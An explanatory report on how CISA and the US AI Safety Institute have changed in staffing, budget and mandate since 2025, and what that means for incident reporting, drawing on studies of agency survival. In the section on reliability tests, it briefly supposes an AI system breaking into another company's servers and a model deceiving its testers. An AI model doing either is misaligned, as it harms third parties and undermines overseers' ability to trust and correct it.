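# Staffing, budget and mandate changes at CISA and the US AI Safety Institute since 2025, and what they mean for incident reporting

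## CISA, the AI Safety Institute and what a standing incident response function needs

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps defend civilian computer networks and critical infrastructure, such as power, water and telephone systems. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a much smaller office that tested advanced AI models. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards laboratory. Both changed a great deal after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. CISA lost about a third of its staff that year, and the institute has been renamed twice.

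CISA and the AI Safety Institute each sit inside a department, under leaders whom the president or a cabinet secretary can replace. A company that reports a break-in hands over embarrassing and sometimes legally risky information, often in the middle of a crisis. It expects someone to read the report, help, warn others who face the same danger and keep the details private. A standing incident response function is a permanently staffed service that does all this. Companies can rely on it only if it keeps working through a change of president, and through changes of appointees or priorities within one presidency.

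### CISA in January 2025

The *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, enacted that November, turned an existing DHS directorate into CISA, an agency whose director reports to the secretary of homeland security. The director's duties include "asset response", which under the act includes giving technical help to those affected by an incident, identifying others who may be at risk, assessing how the incident could spread through an industry or region, sharing information with the investigators pursuing the attackers, and advising on how to use federal resources to recover.

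Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, places a national cybersecurity and communications integration center inside CISA. The center's functions include receiving and analyzing incident reports, helping on request and passing on warnings.

Federal agencies have to report their incidents to CISA. A 2014 law required DHS to operate an incident center for the government's own systems, and CISA runs it, according to a CISA filing on OMB.report. Companies and state and local governments mostly reported by choice. CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* asks every organization that suffers a cyber incident to report it, even if no rule requires it to. In 2022, Congress told CISA to write regulations requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents and ransom payments, but CISA had not finished them by January 2025.

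### The AI Safety Institute in January 2025

The institute had no statute of its own. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it the week President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, to carry out the duties the order gave the department. The institute was to help write standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test models. A year later the department reported that it had staffed the institute and formed an AI safety consortium of about 280 members. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return.

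All of this was voluntary. Transformer's July 2026 article about the renamed center, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center's staff. NIST, which hosts the center, has a firmer legal basis for its AI work. Its *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* cites acts of Congress behind that work, including the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. But a mandate to work on AI does not oblige NIST to keep a particular office open, and Congress had still not formally authorized the center by June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

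Members of Congress have tried several times to establish the institute in law. In 2024 House members sought to establish and fund it through an appropriations bill, according to Brookings's *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*. A Senate committee approved a separate bill that year, and four senators revived it in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced its own version in June 2026.

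The institute did not run an incident response desk. Its tasks did not include running a hotline or sending teams to victims, and NIST lists neither on its page for the office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The institute's history is therefore good evidence about how stable a host is when its mandate rests on an official's decision, but no evidence about how well such a host responds to incidents.

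### One report, from receipt to storage

Suppose that late on a Saturday night, a town's water utility finds ransomware on the computers that control its pumps. The arrangements described below are CISA's real ones.

A standing incident response function needs someone to take reports. At CISA, a hub named CISA Central accepts them by phone and email around the clock. Its phone number is the same as on CISA's *Contact Us* page of December 2020, which matters because utilities print such numbers in emergency plans and may not check them again for years. Since 2024, CISA has also had an online portal where users can save and update a report, share it with third parties and talk informally with CISA staff, as MeriTalk described at its launch. CISA asks who the victim is, how the victim discovered the incident, which weaknesses the attacker used, how the incident has affected services and people's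 safety, and what the victim has done so far. It also asks for technical evidence such as suspicious internet addresses and samples of the malicious software.

Few people reporting an incident know all that on the first night. CISA tells them to send what they have at once and add more later, so information arrives over several days and the host needs staff on duty throughout. It also helps if they already know someone to contact. CISA has ten regional offices, with cybersecurity advisors who work with local operators before incidents happen, and a utility manager may well call one of them before trying a national number.

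Next, analysts have to judge whether the incident is isolated or part of a campaign. They need earlier reports to compare it with, and enough knowledge of water systems to tell a nuisance from a danger to public health. Congress told the secretary to provide CISA with analysts of "appropriate expertise and experience" who hold suitable security clearances. The provision sets no minimum number, so a secretary could presumably cut the analytical staff substantially and still comply with its wording.

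The utility will also want help. The U.S. Code requires CISA's center to maintain incident response teams that can help owners restore service, identify what the intruder did and recommend fixes. But under the same section, whether any particular victim gets assistance is at the director's "sole and unreviewable discretion", and helping one victim gives others no right to similar help. The utility therefore has no legal claim to a team, and the help it can expect depends on how many responders CISA has and how the director ranks competing requests.

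Other utilities may run the same vulnerable equipment. Warning them requires channels they already read, and sometimes legal power. If CISA finds a vulnerable control system on the internet but doesn't know who owns it, its director can subpoena the information needed to identify and notify the owner. The system must relate to critical infrastructure, and each subpoena can cover no more than 20 devices or systems. A private information-sharing group could send the same warning to its members, but it could not compel an internet provider to identify an unknown owner.

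The report then stays in CISA's files, perhaps for years. It may contain the layout of the utility's network and an account of its mistakes. Congress made the secretary responsible for protecting such material from unauthorized disclosure and for seeing that officials use it only in their official duties. CISA also uses the Traffic Light Protocol, whose color labels show how far recipients may pass information on. Organizations that report incidents also worry about legal exposure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies a legal shield when they shared threat information with the government, but it expired at the start of October 2025. Forno (2025), a cybersecurity researcher, predicted in *Federal shutdown deals blow to already hobbled cybersecurity agency* that many companies would now have lawyers review whatever they meant to share, which takes time. This is a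 forecast, but the mechanism is plausible, and a warning that waits three days for a lawyer is much less useful to the next victim.

Confidentiality is unusual among these needs because it has to last after the current secretary leaves. A utility that reports under one secretary also has to trust later secretaries, who will inherit the files.

### How a mandate is made and unmade

A mandate is the set of tasks a body has been given, and how easily they can be removed depends on who assigned them. Congress assigned CISA's by statute, so only another statute can remove them, which requires both chambers and usually the president's signature. The secretary of homeland security can still move functions within CISA after certifying to Congress that the move is necessary, briefing the committees and informing the public, all at least 60 days ahead. The secretary can also delegate further duties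 to the director. As the provisions on analysts and on assistance show, a duty can remain in law while the capacity to perform it shrinks.

A president can also assign tasks by executive order, but the next president can revoke the order on the first day. Executive Order 14110 required companies developing certain powerful AI models to report to the government on the models' training and testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, which ended the reporting requirement. An order of June 2026 added work, giving CISA, the Treasury and other security offices 30 days to form a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service.

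A mandate that rests on a secretary's decision is the easiest to change. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute that way, so Secretary Howard Lutnick needed no vote in Congress to rename it and restate its tasks in June 2025, which he did in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The institute survived the revocation of Order 14110, which it was meant to serve, and the new administration found other uses for its staff. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the House bill, said that much of the work had carried over between administrations, but that it would be unhealthy for each new one to start its own agency.

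### How the money arrives

An agency can do little with its assigned tasks unless it has funds, which come through a separate process. Each year the president sends Congress a nonbinding budget request. Forno noted that the fiscal 2026 request would have cut CISA's headcount by nearly a third. Congress then decides how much money to grant by law, and that money is called the appropriation.

An authorization gives a program a legal basis and often names a sum, but it doesn't provide the money. The AI center had $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year, though he thinks the need is closer to $100 million. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the funds.

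Congress often fails to pass appropriations by the start of the fiscal year on October 1. It can then pass a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends funding, usually at about the previous year's level and without money for new programs. If it passes nothing, the result is a lapse in appropriations, commonly called a shutdown. Only excepted staff, generally those who protect life or property, keep working, and their pay is delayed. CISA has a statutory mandate, but only about one-third of its employees kept working when a lapse began on October 1, 2025.

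Official documents count staff in at least three ways. Positions are funded jobs, filled or not. Full-time equivalents are paid work-years. Staff on board are the people employed on a given day. An office with 100 positions that leaves 20 vacant all year and fills another 10 only at midyear has 75 full-time equivalents and, in December, 80 staff on board. Comparing its positions in one year with its staff on board in the next would suggest a cut even if staffing had not changed.

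### Four tests of reliability

The water utility's needs can serve as a yardstick for any body that offers to take incident reports. They come down to four tests:

- The service is reachable. A reporter gets through at any hour, including during a shutdown, and the published numbers and familiar contacts still lead to someone.
- It can act. There are enough skilled people, with the necessary legal powers, to assess the report, help the victim and warn others while the warning is still useful.
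- It keeps confidences. The law protects what the reporter hands over, officials follow the law, and the protection lasts after they leave.
- Its mandate still covers the incident. The body's current tasks include this kind of event, so that staff may work on it and the reporter need not look for another office.

A body can meet one of these requirements without meeting the next. For example, a hotline may have an operator on every shift but no team to send.

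The mandate test is the hardest to apply to AI. If an AI system breaks into another company's servers, that is a cyber incident, and CISA's statute plainly covers it. But if a developer finds that a model has been deceiving its testers, and no outside network has been harmed, the finding fits poorly with CISA's tasks, which concern risks to information systems and infrastructure. The AI Safety Institute had the expertise to understand such a report, but after January 20, 2025, no order required a developer to send one, and the institute had no office to receive it.

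## What theory and statistical studies say about political turnover and agencies

Congress set CISA's mandate by statute, while the Commerce Department set the AI center's by its own decision. Political scientists have long studied whether such differences affect how long an agency lasts and how well it works. The studies below measured how often US agencies end, who leaves after an election and what happens where top jobs stay empty. None of them measured incident response, and most of their data end before CISA existed.

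### Opponents help design agencies

In 1989 the political scientist Terry Moe set out a theory of why agencies are structured the way they are. Wikisum's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, a set of anonymous reading notes, quotes the main steps. An agency's opponents keep looking for chances to impose structures that hamper its work and open it to outside control. Its supporters have to keep defending it, and the president tries to bring it into line with the administration's wider priorities. Moe thought the choices made at an agency's founding usually last longest and matter most.

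Politicians who expect to lose power someday may deliberately give a new agency an awkward structure, with rules that make it hard for their successors to turn it to other uses but that may also get in the way of its own managers. *Crisis in Bureaucracy*, an article that applies this kind of theory to the creation of DHS, adds that lawmakers sometimes design agencies in response to a crisis, and that the effects of large reorganizations are uncertain.

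Rui de Figueiredo, another political scientist, objected that Moe's theory ignores how much political uncertainty varies. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, he modeled the contest between rivals as an endlessly repeated game and found conditions under which reciprocity maintains stability even as power changes hands. An agency that both parties want may therefore be fairly safe without much legal protection. The AI center, which has sponsors in both parties, could be such a case.

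In *Agencies by Presidential Design*, Howell and Lewis (2002) examined 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995 and found that presidents and their appointees had created more than half of them without new legislation. They created 43 by executive order, 172 by order of a department secretary or agency head, and 30 by reorganization plans, which took effect unless Congress stepped in. Moe and Howell argue in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* that presidents can do so much alone precisely because the Constitution does not spell out the power.

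Presidents kept close control of the agencies they created. None of the agencies created by executive or departmental order had fixed terms for political appointees, compared with about a third of those created by legislation. Agencies created by statute had lasted 17.6 years on average, compared with 12.1 years for those created by departmental order and 8.8 years for those created by executive order. These averages understate the true lifetimes because many of the agencies were still running when the data ended, and Howell and Lewis did not correct for that.

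An agency created by executive order still needs money, and Congress can close it by not providing any. Congress often funds such an agency, because by the time it votes the agency has employees and supporters. President Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order after Republicans had rejected the idea, and by the time Congress took up a statute for it, the Peace Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. The AI center is in a comparable position on a much smaller scale, with several years of funding and no statute of its own.

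### When officials bother to become experts

A response team depends on its members' knowledge, much of which takes years to learn. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a formal model of when officials make the effort to learn. The model has two players, a legislature and an official, and two periods.

In each period the legislature sets the official's discretion, D, and the official then picks a policy x between −D and D. The outcome is y = x + ω, where ω is a random shock representing everything the official doesn't control. An official who has acquired expertise, at a cost c, sees the shock before choosing a policy and can adjust for it, while an official without expertise chooses without seeing it.

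Some officials, the "zealots", care about the outcome. The others, the "slackers", care only about pay, which is lower in government than outside. An official who wants to stay for the second period keeps the job with probability p, which represents job security.

In this model, slackers never become experts because they gain nothing from it. Zealots do so only if they expect to stay long enough to use what they learn and to have some say over policy. If p is close to zero, expertise is too hard to acquire, or government pay falls too far below outside pay, nobody becomes an expert and the agency fills with clerks. The legislature can therefore have experts with strong policy views or no experts, but not the traditional ideal of "neutral competence", in which skilled officials serve any government with equal commitment.

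The article deduces this from assumptions and does not test it on data. The argument also covers only skills that lose value outside government, although Gailmard and Patty note that a partial loss is enough. In incident response, an analyst who can take malware apart can sell that skill to a private firm, but knowing which water utilities use the same pump controller, which managers answer the phone at night and what last year's reports contained is worth much less elsewhere. Job insecurity should therefore discourage staff from learning about the utilities, while the malware analyst may keep learning and then leave.

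Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) model politicians who cannot bind themselves by contract not to meddle in their experts' work. In the model, well-designed pay and promotion rules partly make up for this, and the right rules depend on whether private employers value the expertise. A company that reports an incident faces a similar difficulty, because today's secretary can't personally guarantee how a successor will behave. A statute can restrict the successor until Congress changes it.

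### How often agencies end

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of 421 agencies was biased toward survivors because it left out every agency that started after 1923 and closed before 1973. It found that only 27 had ended, which seemed to confirm what political scientists had assumed for years, that agencies almost never die.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) corrected for this by including every agency created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the *United States Government Manual*, except advisory bodies and a few other categories. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, not the 62 percent given in the article.

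Lewis then estimated what raises an agency's hazard, meaning its chance of ending in a given year if it has survived until then. He used a Cox model, which estimates how much a condition multiplies the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes as an agency ages. Having a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded raised the hazard by about 67 percent. The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as it was under divided government. It rose most, by 236 percent, when full control passed from one party to the other.

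Percentages like these make the risk sound greater than it is. Lewis also calculated that agencies under full control by the other party were about 20 percent less likely to last 10 years and 25 percent less likely to last 30.

Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. That seems to favor CISA over the AI center, and to support the bills that would establish the center in law. But passing one of those bills wouldn't necessarily halve the center's risk, because Congress tends to legislate for agencies that already have support, and that support may explain part of the difference. Lewis controlled for several agency characteristics, but an observational study can't fully rule this out.

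Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Renaming alone did not count, nor did moving an agency whole into a larger one. The AI center has been renamed twice but has stayed at NIST, so it would count as having survived. CISA would also count as having survived 2025, with no sign of trouble. Lewis's figures therefore miss much of the disruption that matters to a company with an incident to report. However, the work of a terminated agency usually continues somewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining functions.

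Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of termination peaks about five years after it starts, contrary to the old belief that the risk only falls with age. The AI center will turn five in late 2028, around the time of the presidential election. The pattern is an average across many kinds of agencies and a poor basis for predicting what will happen to one office, but it does suggest that surviving the first three years is weak evidence that an agency will last.

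Lewis left open whether insulation from presidential control adds protection beyond a statute. He took up this question in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) and found that insulated agencies last longer. Insulation can include fixed terms, boards with members from both parties, and a place outside the cabinet departments. CISA and the AI center are both inside departments, so they lack whatever protection that last feature gives.

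Congress can also disrupt an agency's work without changing the agency itself. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed federal programs after their creation and found that restructurings and terminations were common and that funding changed significantly. They argue that a Congress is most likely to transform, cut or end a program when its partisan makeup differs greatly from that of the Congress that created the program. This study may be the more relevant of the two, since a response service is closer in scale to a program than to an agency. It also shows why a statute offers limited protection, since the Congress that passes it can't commit the next one to pay for it.

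### Departures, slow answers and vacant jobs

Agencies that survive an election can still lose experienced staff. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) looks for such departures in federal personnel records. The records cover 3.5 million employees from 1988 to 2011, a period with four presidential transitions, according to *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

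Career staff mostly stayed. The clearest effect was among senior executives, the career managers just below the political appointees. Their departure rate rose by 20 percent, or 1.6 percentage points, at the start of a new administration, which implies a rise from about 8 percent a year to about 9.6 percent. Vanderbilt University (2017) reported that after Trump's first election the researchers expected more resignations at traditionally liberal agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Over an administration's first three years, political factors raised senior turnover by an estimated 30.9 percent in some agencies.

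The effect could reverse at lower levels. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Senior Civil Servants Quit When the White House Changes Hands* reports that upper-level employees who did not yet manage anyone became less likely to leave in the first year, perhaps because they hoped to fill their bosses' jobs. This is reassuring for an incident response team, because the people who answer reports are mostly not senior executives.

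These records describe ordinary transitions, in which people choose to leave. They contain nothing like CISA's loss of about a third of its staff in 2025, so it would be wrong to use the 1988–2011 rates to predict the effects of the next transition. The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* suggests that conditions have also changed across the government. Trump's non-Senate-confirmed appointees have been leaving in record numbers, and the career Senior Executive Service is at its smallest in at least 25 years.

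Wood and Lewis (2017), in *Agency Performance Challenges and Agency Politicization*, also tested how agencies respond to outsiders, using requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for government records. Lewis and Wood's *FOIA Measurement Project Codebook* describes multiple requests to 132 agencies in May 2011. The study compared these with congressional committees' requests for the same information at about the same time.

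In an early version of their study, Lewis and Wood (2011) reported that agencies with a higher share of political appointees answered more slowly and withheld information more often. In the published article, Wood and Lewis were more cautious, finding "modest evidence" of a relationship between politicization and unresponsiveness.

The study is relevant here because requesting records is somewhat like reporting an incident: in both cases, someone outside the agency writes to it and waits for an answer. The likeness is limited, since a records request asks officials to disclose information, and an extra month's wait doesn't shut down anyone's equipment. The comparison across agencies also can't establish that appointees cause delay, because presidents may send more appointees to agencies that already work badly. More recent figures can't establish a cause either. The Energy Department's overdue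 FOIA requests rose 40 percent, from 1,629 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 2,277 a year later, according to NOTUS, but the increase could come from fewer staff, more requests or both.

Vacant leadership jobs also disrupt agencies. More than 1,100 federal posts require Senate confirmation, and the Center for Effective Government describes growing vacancies among them, many filled by acting officials. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2023) matched vacancies during the first Trump administration with a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated their own agencies. Agencies with vacancies of three to four years scored about one standard deviation lower than agencies with confirmed leaders. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is the gap between an agency in the middle and one that outscores only about a sixth of the others.

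Two explanations fit this result. Vacancies may themselves cause the harm, because an acting official who might have only weeks left avoids starting a long-term strategy, as the Center for Presidential Transition (2024) suggests. Or a president may neglect an agency in several ways at once, and vacancies are just the easiest to count. The survey also measures executives' opinions of their agencies, not the service that users receive.

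*Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies*, a follow-up by Piper, Richardson and Lewis, mentions scholars' concern that vacancies give outsiders less reason to invest time and resources in an agency. In incident reporting, a company makes that kind of investment when it trains its staff to use CISA's portal, gets to know a regional advisor and writes the hotline number into its emergency plan.

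### A simple model of the reporter's choice

The following model links this research to a company's decision whether to report. It is an illustration, and nearly all its numbers are assumptions.

Let B be the benefit the company expects if the body does everything it promised, and C the burden of disclosure, such as lawyers' fees, staff time and embarrassment. Let q be the chance that the body retains its capacity and keeps its promises for as long as the company needs it to. A company that is free to choose will report if q × B > C.

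Suppose the chance of a change that disrupts the body is the same each year, h. The chance of getting through T years without one is then q = (1−h)^T. If h is 0.15 and T is 4, q is 0.85^4, or about 0.52, so the expected benefit has to be almost twice the cost before the company reports.

| Yearly chance of disruption (h) | Continuity over 1 year | Over 4 years | Over 8 years | Benefit needed per $1 of cost, 4 years |
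|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 | $1.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.43 | $1.52 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.27 | $1.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.10 | $3.16 |

Lewis's data offer a rough starting point for estimating h. His 251 terminations occurred over about 6,500 agency-years, which is just under 4 percent a year and would put four-year continuity at about 0.85. For h to reach 0.15, damaging changes short of termination, such as deep staff cuts or a new mandate, would have to be nearly three times as common as terminations. This is easy to believe of a small office that exists by a secretary's decision. It is less obvious for a large statutory agency, and none of these studies measured it.

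The simple version probably makes reporting look too attractive, because it assumes that a company loses only the benefit when a promise is broken. The agency still has the files, and if a later secretary uses a report against the company or lets it leak, the company is worse off than if it had kept quiet. In the worst case, every disruption causes this extra loss, L, and the company reports only if q × B > C + (1−q) × L. With a benefit (B) of 3, a cost (C) of 1 and a four-year horizon, the company reports as long as h is below about 0.24 if L is 0, but only below about 0.12 if L is 2. Legal protection that survives a change of leadership lowers L, so it can keep companies reporting even when h is high.

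The risk of disruption also varies from year to year. If the annual risk is 0.05 for three years and 0.40 in the fourth, an agency has a 0.51 chance of getting through all four years without disruption, almost the same as with a steady annual risk of 0.15. But a company that needs the agency for only one of the low-risk years has a 0.95 chance of avoiding disruption. Companies may therefore report freely in the middle of a presidential term and hold back as an election approaches.

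The model doesn't cover some incidents. A company that is legally required to report cannot choose whether to do so, although it can still decide how much to volunteer beyond the required minimum. The regulations that Congress ordered in 2022 would put many infrastructure operators in that position. The model also matters little in emergencies. A water utility with ransomware on its pumps needs help within hours, so T is a few days and q is close to 1 whatever happens after the next election. The utility's main concern is whether CISA has a team available that night.

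The model also counts every change as harmful, but new leaders may hire more responders or fix a service that worked badly. A company that expected such improvements would give the body better odds than those in the table.

The benefit of reporting, B, depends partly on whether other companies report, because analysts need those reports to recognize a campaign and warn the next victim. If a visible disruption persuades some companies to stop reporting, B falls for the rest, and a few of them may stop as well. The drop in reporting could therefore last longer than the disruption.

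### From whole agencies to one small team

Nearly all the statistics above describe whole agencies, some of them very large. The agencies in Howell and Lewis's data that began with a departmental order and had their own budget line asked for $2.5 billion on average, in 1992 dollars, while the AI center's budget is $10 million. Lewis left out programs and offices too small to be listed in the *Government Manual*, so a response team inside CISA would not appear in his data.

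Being small could either endanger or protect a team. Small teams have few defenders, and Lewis expected small agencies to be easier to terminate, though his measure of size (whether an agency had its own budget line) had no clear effect. Small teams also cost little and may escape attention while politicians argue about something bigger. The finding about party change is probably the most transferable, because it concerns the people who make the decisions, while the exact percentages are much less transferable.

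Agency-wide averages don't show how easily a few departures can disrupt a small team. Keeping one seat occupied around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or slightly more than four people working 40 hours each, before sick leave and vacation. Suppose a team of six covers that seat and can't cover it safely after losing two members. If each member has an 8 percent chance of leaving in a year, independently of the others, and the team can't hire replacements in time, the chance of losing at least two is about 8 percent. That chance rises to about 11 percent if each member leaves at the 9.6 percent rate for senior executives at the start of a new administration, and to about 65 percent if each has a one-in-three chance of leaving.

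The first two rates are for senior executives, not the staff who handle incident reports, and real departures tend to cluster, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale. They suggest that a well-run team can usually absorb an ordinary change of administration, but not a cut as deep as CISA's in 2025 unless managers deliberately spare the response staff.

### The argument for political control

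There is a serious argument that elected leaders should be able to change an agency's political direction. Agencies use public money and public power, and voters have little influence over either unless the people they elect can tell agencies what to do. In *Agency Design and Political Control*, Berry and Gersen found that agencies with more political appointees are more politically responsive. Elections are supposed to produce that responsiveness, though it may concern people who worry about continuity.

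Gailmard and Patty's model strengthens this argument. If the officials who become experts are the ones with unusually strong policy views, rules that protect experts also protect their views. An insulated response body might favor the industries its staff care about, or keep using an old definition of a serious incident, and a new president could do little about it. Lewis similarly quotes Kaufman's warning about "a population of immortals" and treats the termination of some agencies as healthy for public administration.

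Political control can also make an agency more useful to those who report incidents. The June 2026 order that added an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to CISA's work may be an example. If CISA had been free to refuse, or if the change had required a new statute, the work might have started much later.

However, Lewis and Wood argued in their early paper that appointees who make an agency more accountable to the president can make it less accountable to the public if citizens then get slower and less complete answers. The published evidence for this is modest, as noted above, so we can't rely on it heavily by itself.

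A better reply is that leaders can redirect an agency without breaking its existing promises. A new president may reasonably want CISA to help hospitals before banks, have a different director, or spend less. These changes do little harm to a company that reported a break-in last year. But the company is badly hurt if the new leadership uses its report for some other purpose, because it can't take the report back. Elected leaders can therefore be given wide control over future priorities without control over existing reports.

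Staffing is harder to settle this way. A president is entitled to propose a smaller CISA, and Congress to approve it. But if a budget decision leaves a team too small to answer incident reports at night, it has in effect closed the service, even though the mandate still stands and nobody voted to end it.

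## Budget and staffing records: CISA from 2025 to 2026

CISA employed about 3,300 people when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Figures cited at a Senate hearing in November 2026 were nearly 1,000 lower. Between those dates, the administration proposed two rounds of cuts, Congress accepted part of the first, and CISA started hiring again. The published numbers are hard to compare because some are for funded jobs and others are for employees, and because both proposals start from the same baseline.

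### The record by date

The dollar amounts below cover all of CISA's accounts.

| Date | Event | Request | Appropriation | Positions | Full-time equivalents | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump takes office | – | – | 3,732 | 3,294 | about 3,300 |
| March 15, 2025 | Full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 | – | $2.87 billion | – | – | – |
| May 30, 2025 | Detailed request for fiscal 2026 | $2.38 billion | – | 2,649 | 2,324 | – |
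| January 2026 | House and Senate negotiators agree on fiscal 2026 | – | $2.6 billion, not yet law | – | – | – |
| By early 2026 | Last reported headcount | – | – | – | – | 2,389 |
| April 3, 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 | $2.49 billion | – | 2,865 | 2,528 | – |
| April 30, 2026 | DHS appropriations act for fiscal 2026 becomes law | – | probably close to the January figure | – | – | – |
| September 2, 2026 | Continuing resolution to December 11 | – | largely at 2026 levels | – | – | – |
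| November 19, 2026 | Senate hearing on a new director | – | – | – | – | nearly 1,000 below January 2025 |

The headcounts are the least reliable column. MeriTalk's *Mullin*, a June 2026 report on the homeland security secretary's testimony, gives 2,389 as CISA's latest reported workforce. It adds that acting director Nick Andersen told Congress in March, without giving a number, that more people had left during that year's DHS shutdown. The November figure could therefore mean about 2,300 people, or it could repeat the older count, since 2,389 is 911 below 3,300.

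The count of 2,389 staff is 28 percent below 3,300, slightly less than the usual estimate that CISA lost about a third of its staff. That estimate is plausible after the departures of early 2026. Comparing 2,389 with the 3,732 positions gives a 36 percent drop, but the first figure counts people and the second counts funded jobs.

### Fiscal 2026: the request and what Congress did with it

The fiscal 2026 request would have cut CISA's funding by $494.7 million, or 17.2 percent, from its 2025 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the FY2026 DHS Budget Request* (2025). Some coverage gave the cut as $420 million, which counts only operating funds. Those would have fallen from $2.38 billion to $1.96 billion. Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce* first reported $420 million as the total cut and was later corrected. CISA's total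 budget under the request would also have been $2.38 billion, the same figure as its operating budget before the proposed cut.

The request would have cut CISA from 3,732 positions to 2,649, and from 3,294 full-time equivalents to 2,324, a reduction of about 29 percent by either measure. Defense One reported a nearly identical starting figure of 3,292 but called the full-time equivalents "employees". The label matters because the Congressional Research Service warns that neither measure directly indicates how many people an agency has. Hundreds of employees had already left when the request came out, according to Federal News Network, so some of the jobs it proposed to cut were already vacant.

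The headline cut was smaller than the proposed cut to CISA's existing work because the request also gave CISA $238 million for programs that another DHS office, Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction, had been running. These included BioWatch, which monitors the air for biological attacks. Without that money, funding for CISA's existing work would have fallen by about $733 million, or roughly a quarter.

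Congress cut CISA's budget by less than the administration requested. In January 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on $2.6 billion, about $300 million below the existing budget, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service*. They set aside $20 million of the total to fill "critical positions", split evenly among five programs: threat hunting, vulnerability management, federal network monitoring, security programs and security advisors. Assuming each new employee costs $160,000 a year in pay and benefits, each program could hire 25 people. The negotiators also told CISA to keep enough staff to carry out its statutory duties.

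A dispute over immigration enforcement then held up the agreement, and DHS funding lapsed on February 14. Congress passed the department's appropriations act after lawmakers removed the money for the Border Patrol and for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It became law on April 30, 27 days after the president submitted his next request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The $2.6 billion is the negotiators' figure from January, but CISA's final amount is probably close to it because the dispute was about other parts of the department. CISA then had five months left in the fiscal year to spend a full-year appropriation.

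### Fiscal 2027: three sizes for one cut

Reports on the fiscal 2027 request put CISA's cut at $707 million, $361 million or $386 million. All three figures appear to be correct, but they measure different things.

The $707 million is the total for programs the administration wanted to shrink or close. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* explains that CISA would also have gained work, about $300 million and hundreds of people from the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction office. That transfer accounts for most of the difference between the program cuts and the net cut.

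The two net figures differ because they cover different accounts. According to AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*, operations would fall from $2.38 billion to $2.02 billion, procurement would lose $69 million, and research would gain a little over $43 million. Subtracting the research increase from the $361 million operations cut and the procurement cut leaves a net cut of about $387 million, which matches the reported $386 million after rounding. The smaller figure therefore probably covers operations alone.

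SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump's fiscal 2027 budget* suggests another explanation for the gap: the budget documents used different starting points because the 2026 appropriation was still unsettled. The account figures fit the first explanation better, but the starting point does affect the size of the cut. The administration measured its cut from the $2.87 billion that CISA would have received under a full year of stopgap funding. The $2.49 billion request is only about $110 million below the $2.6 billion negotiated in January, though part of the request would pay for the transferred work.

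The staffing cuts in the two budget requests overlap almost completely. The second request would eliminate 867 positions and leave 2,865, so it starts from 3,732, the same number as the previous year's request. It would have funded 216 more positions than the first. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* described the matching loss of 766 full-time equivalents as "another quarter of the staff", which makes it easy to misread the second cut as an addition to the first.

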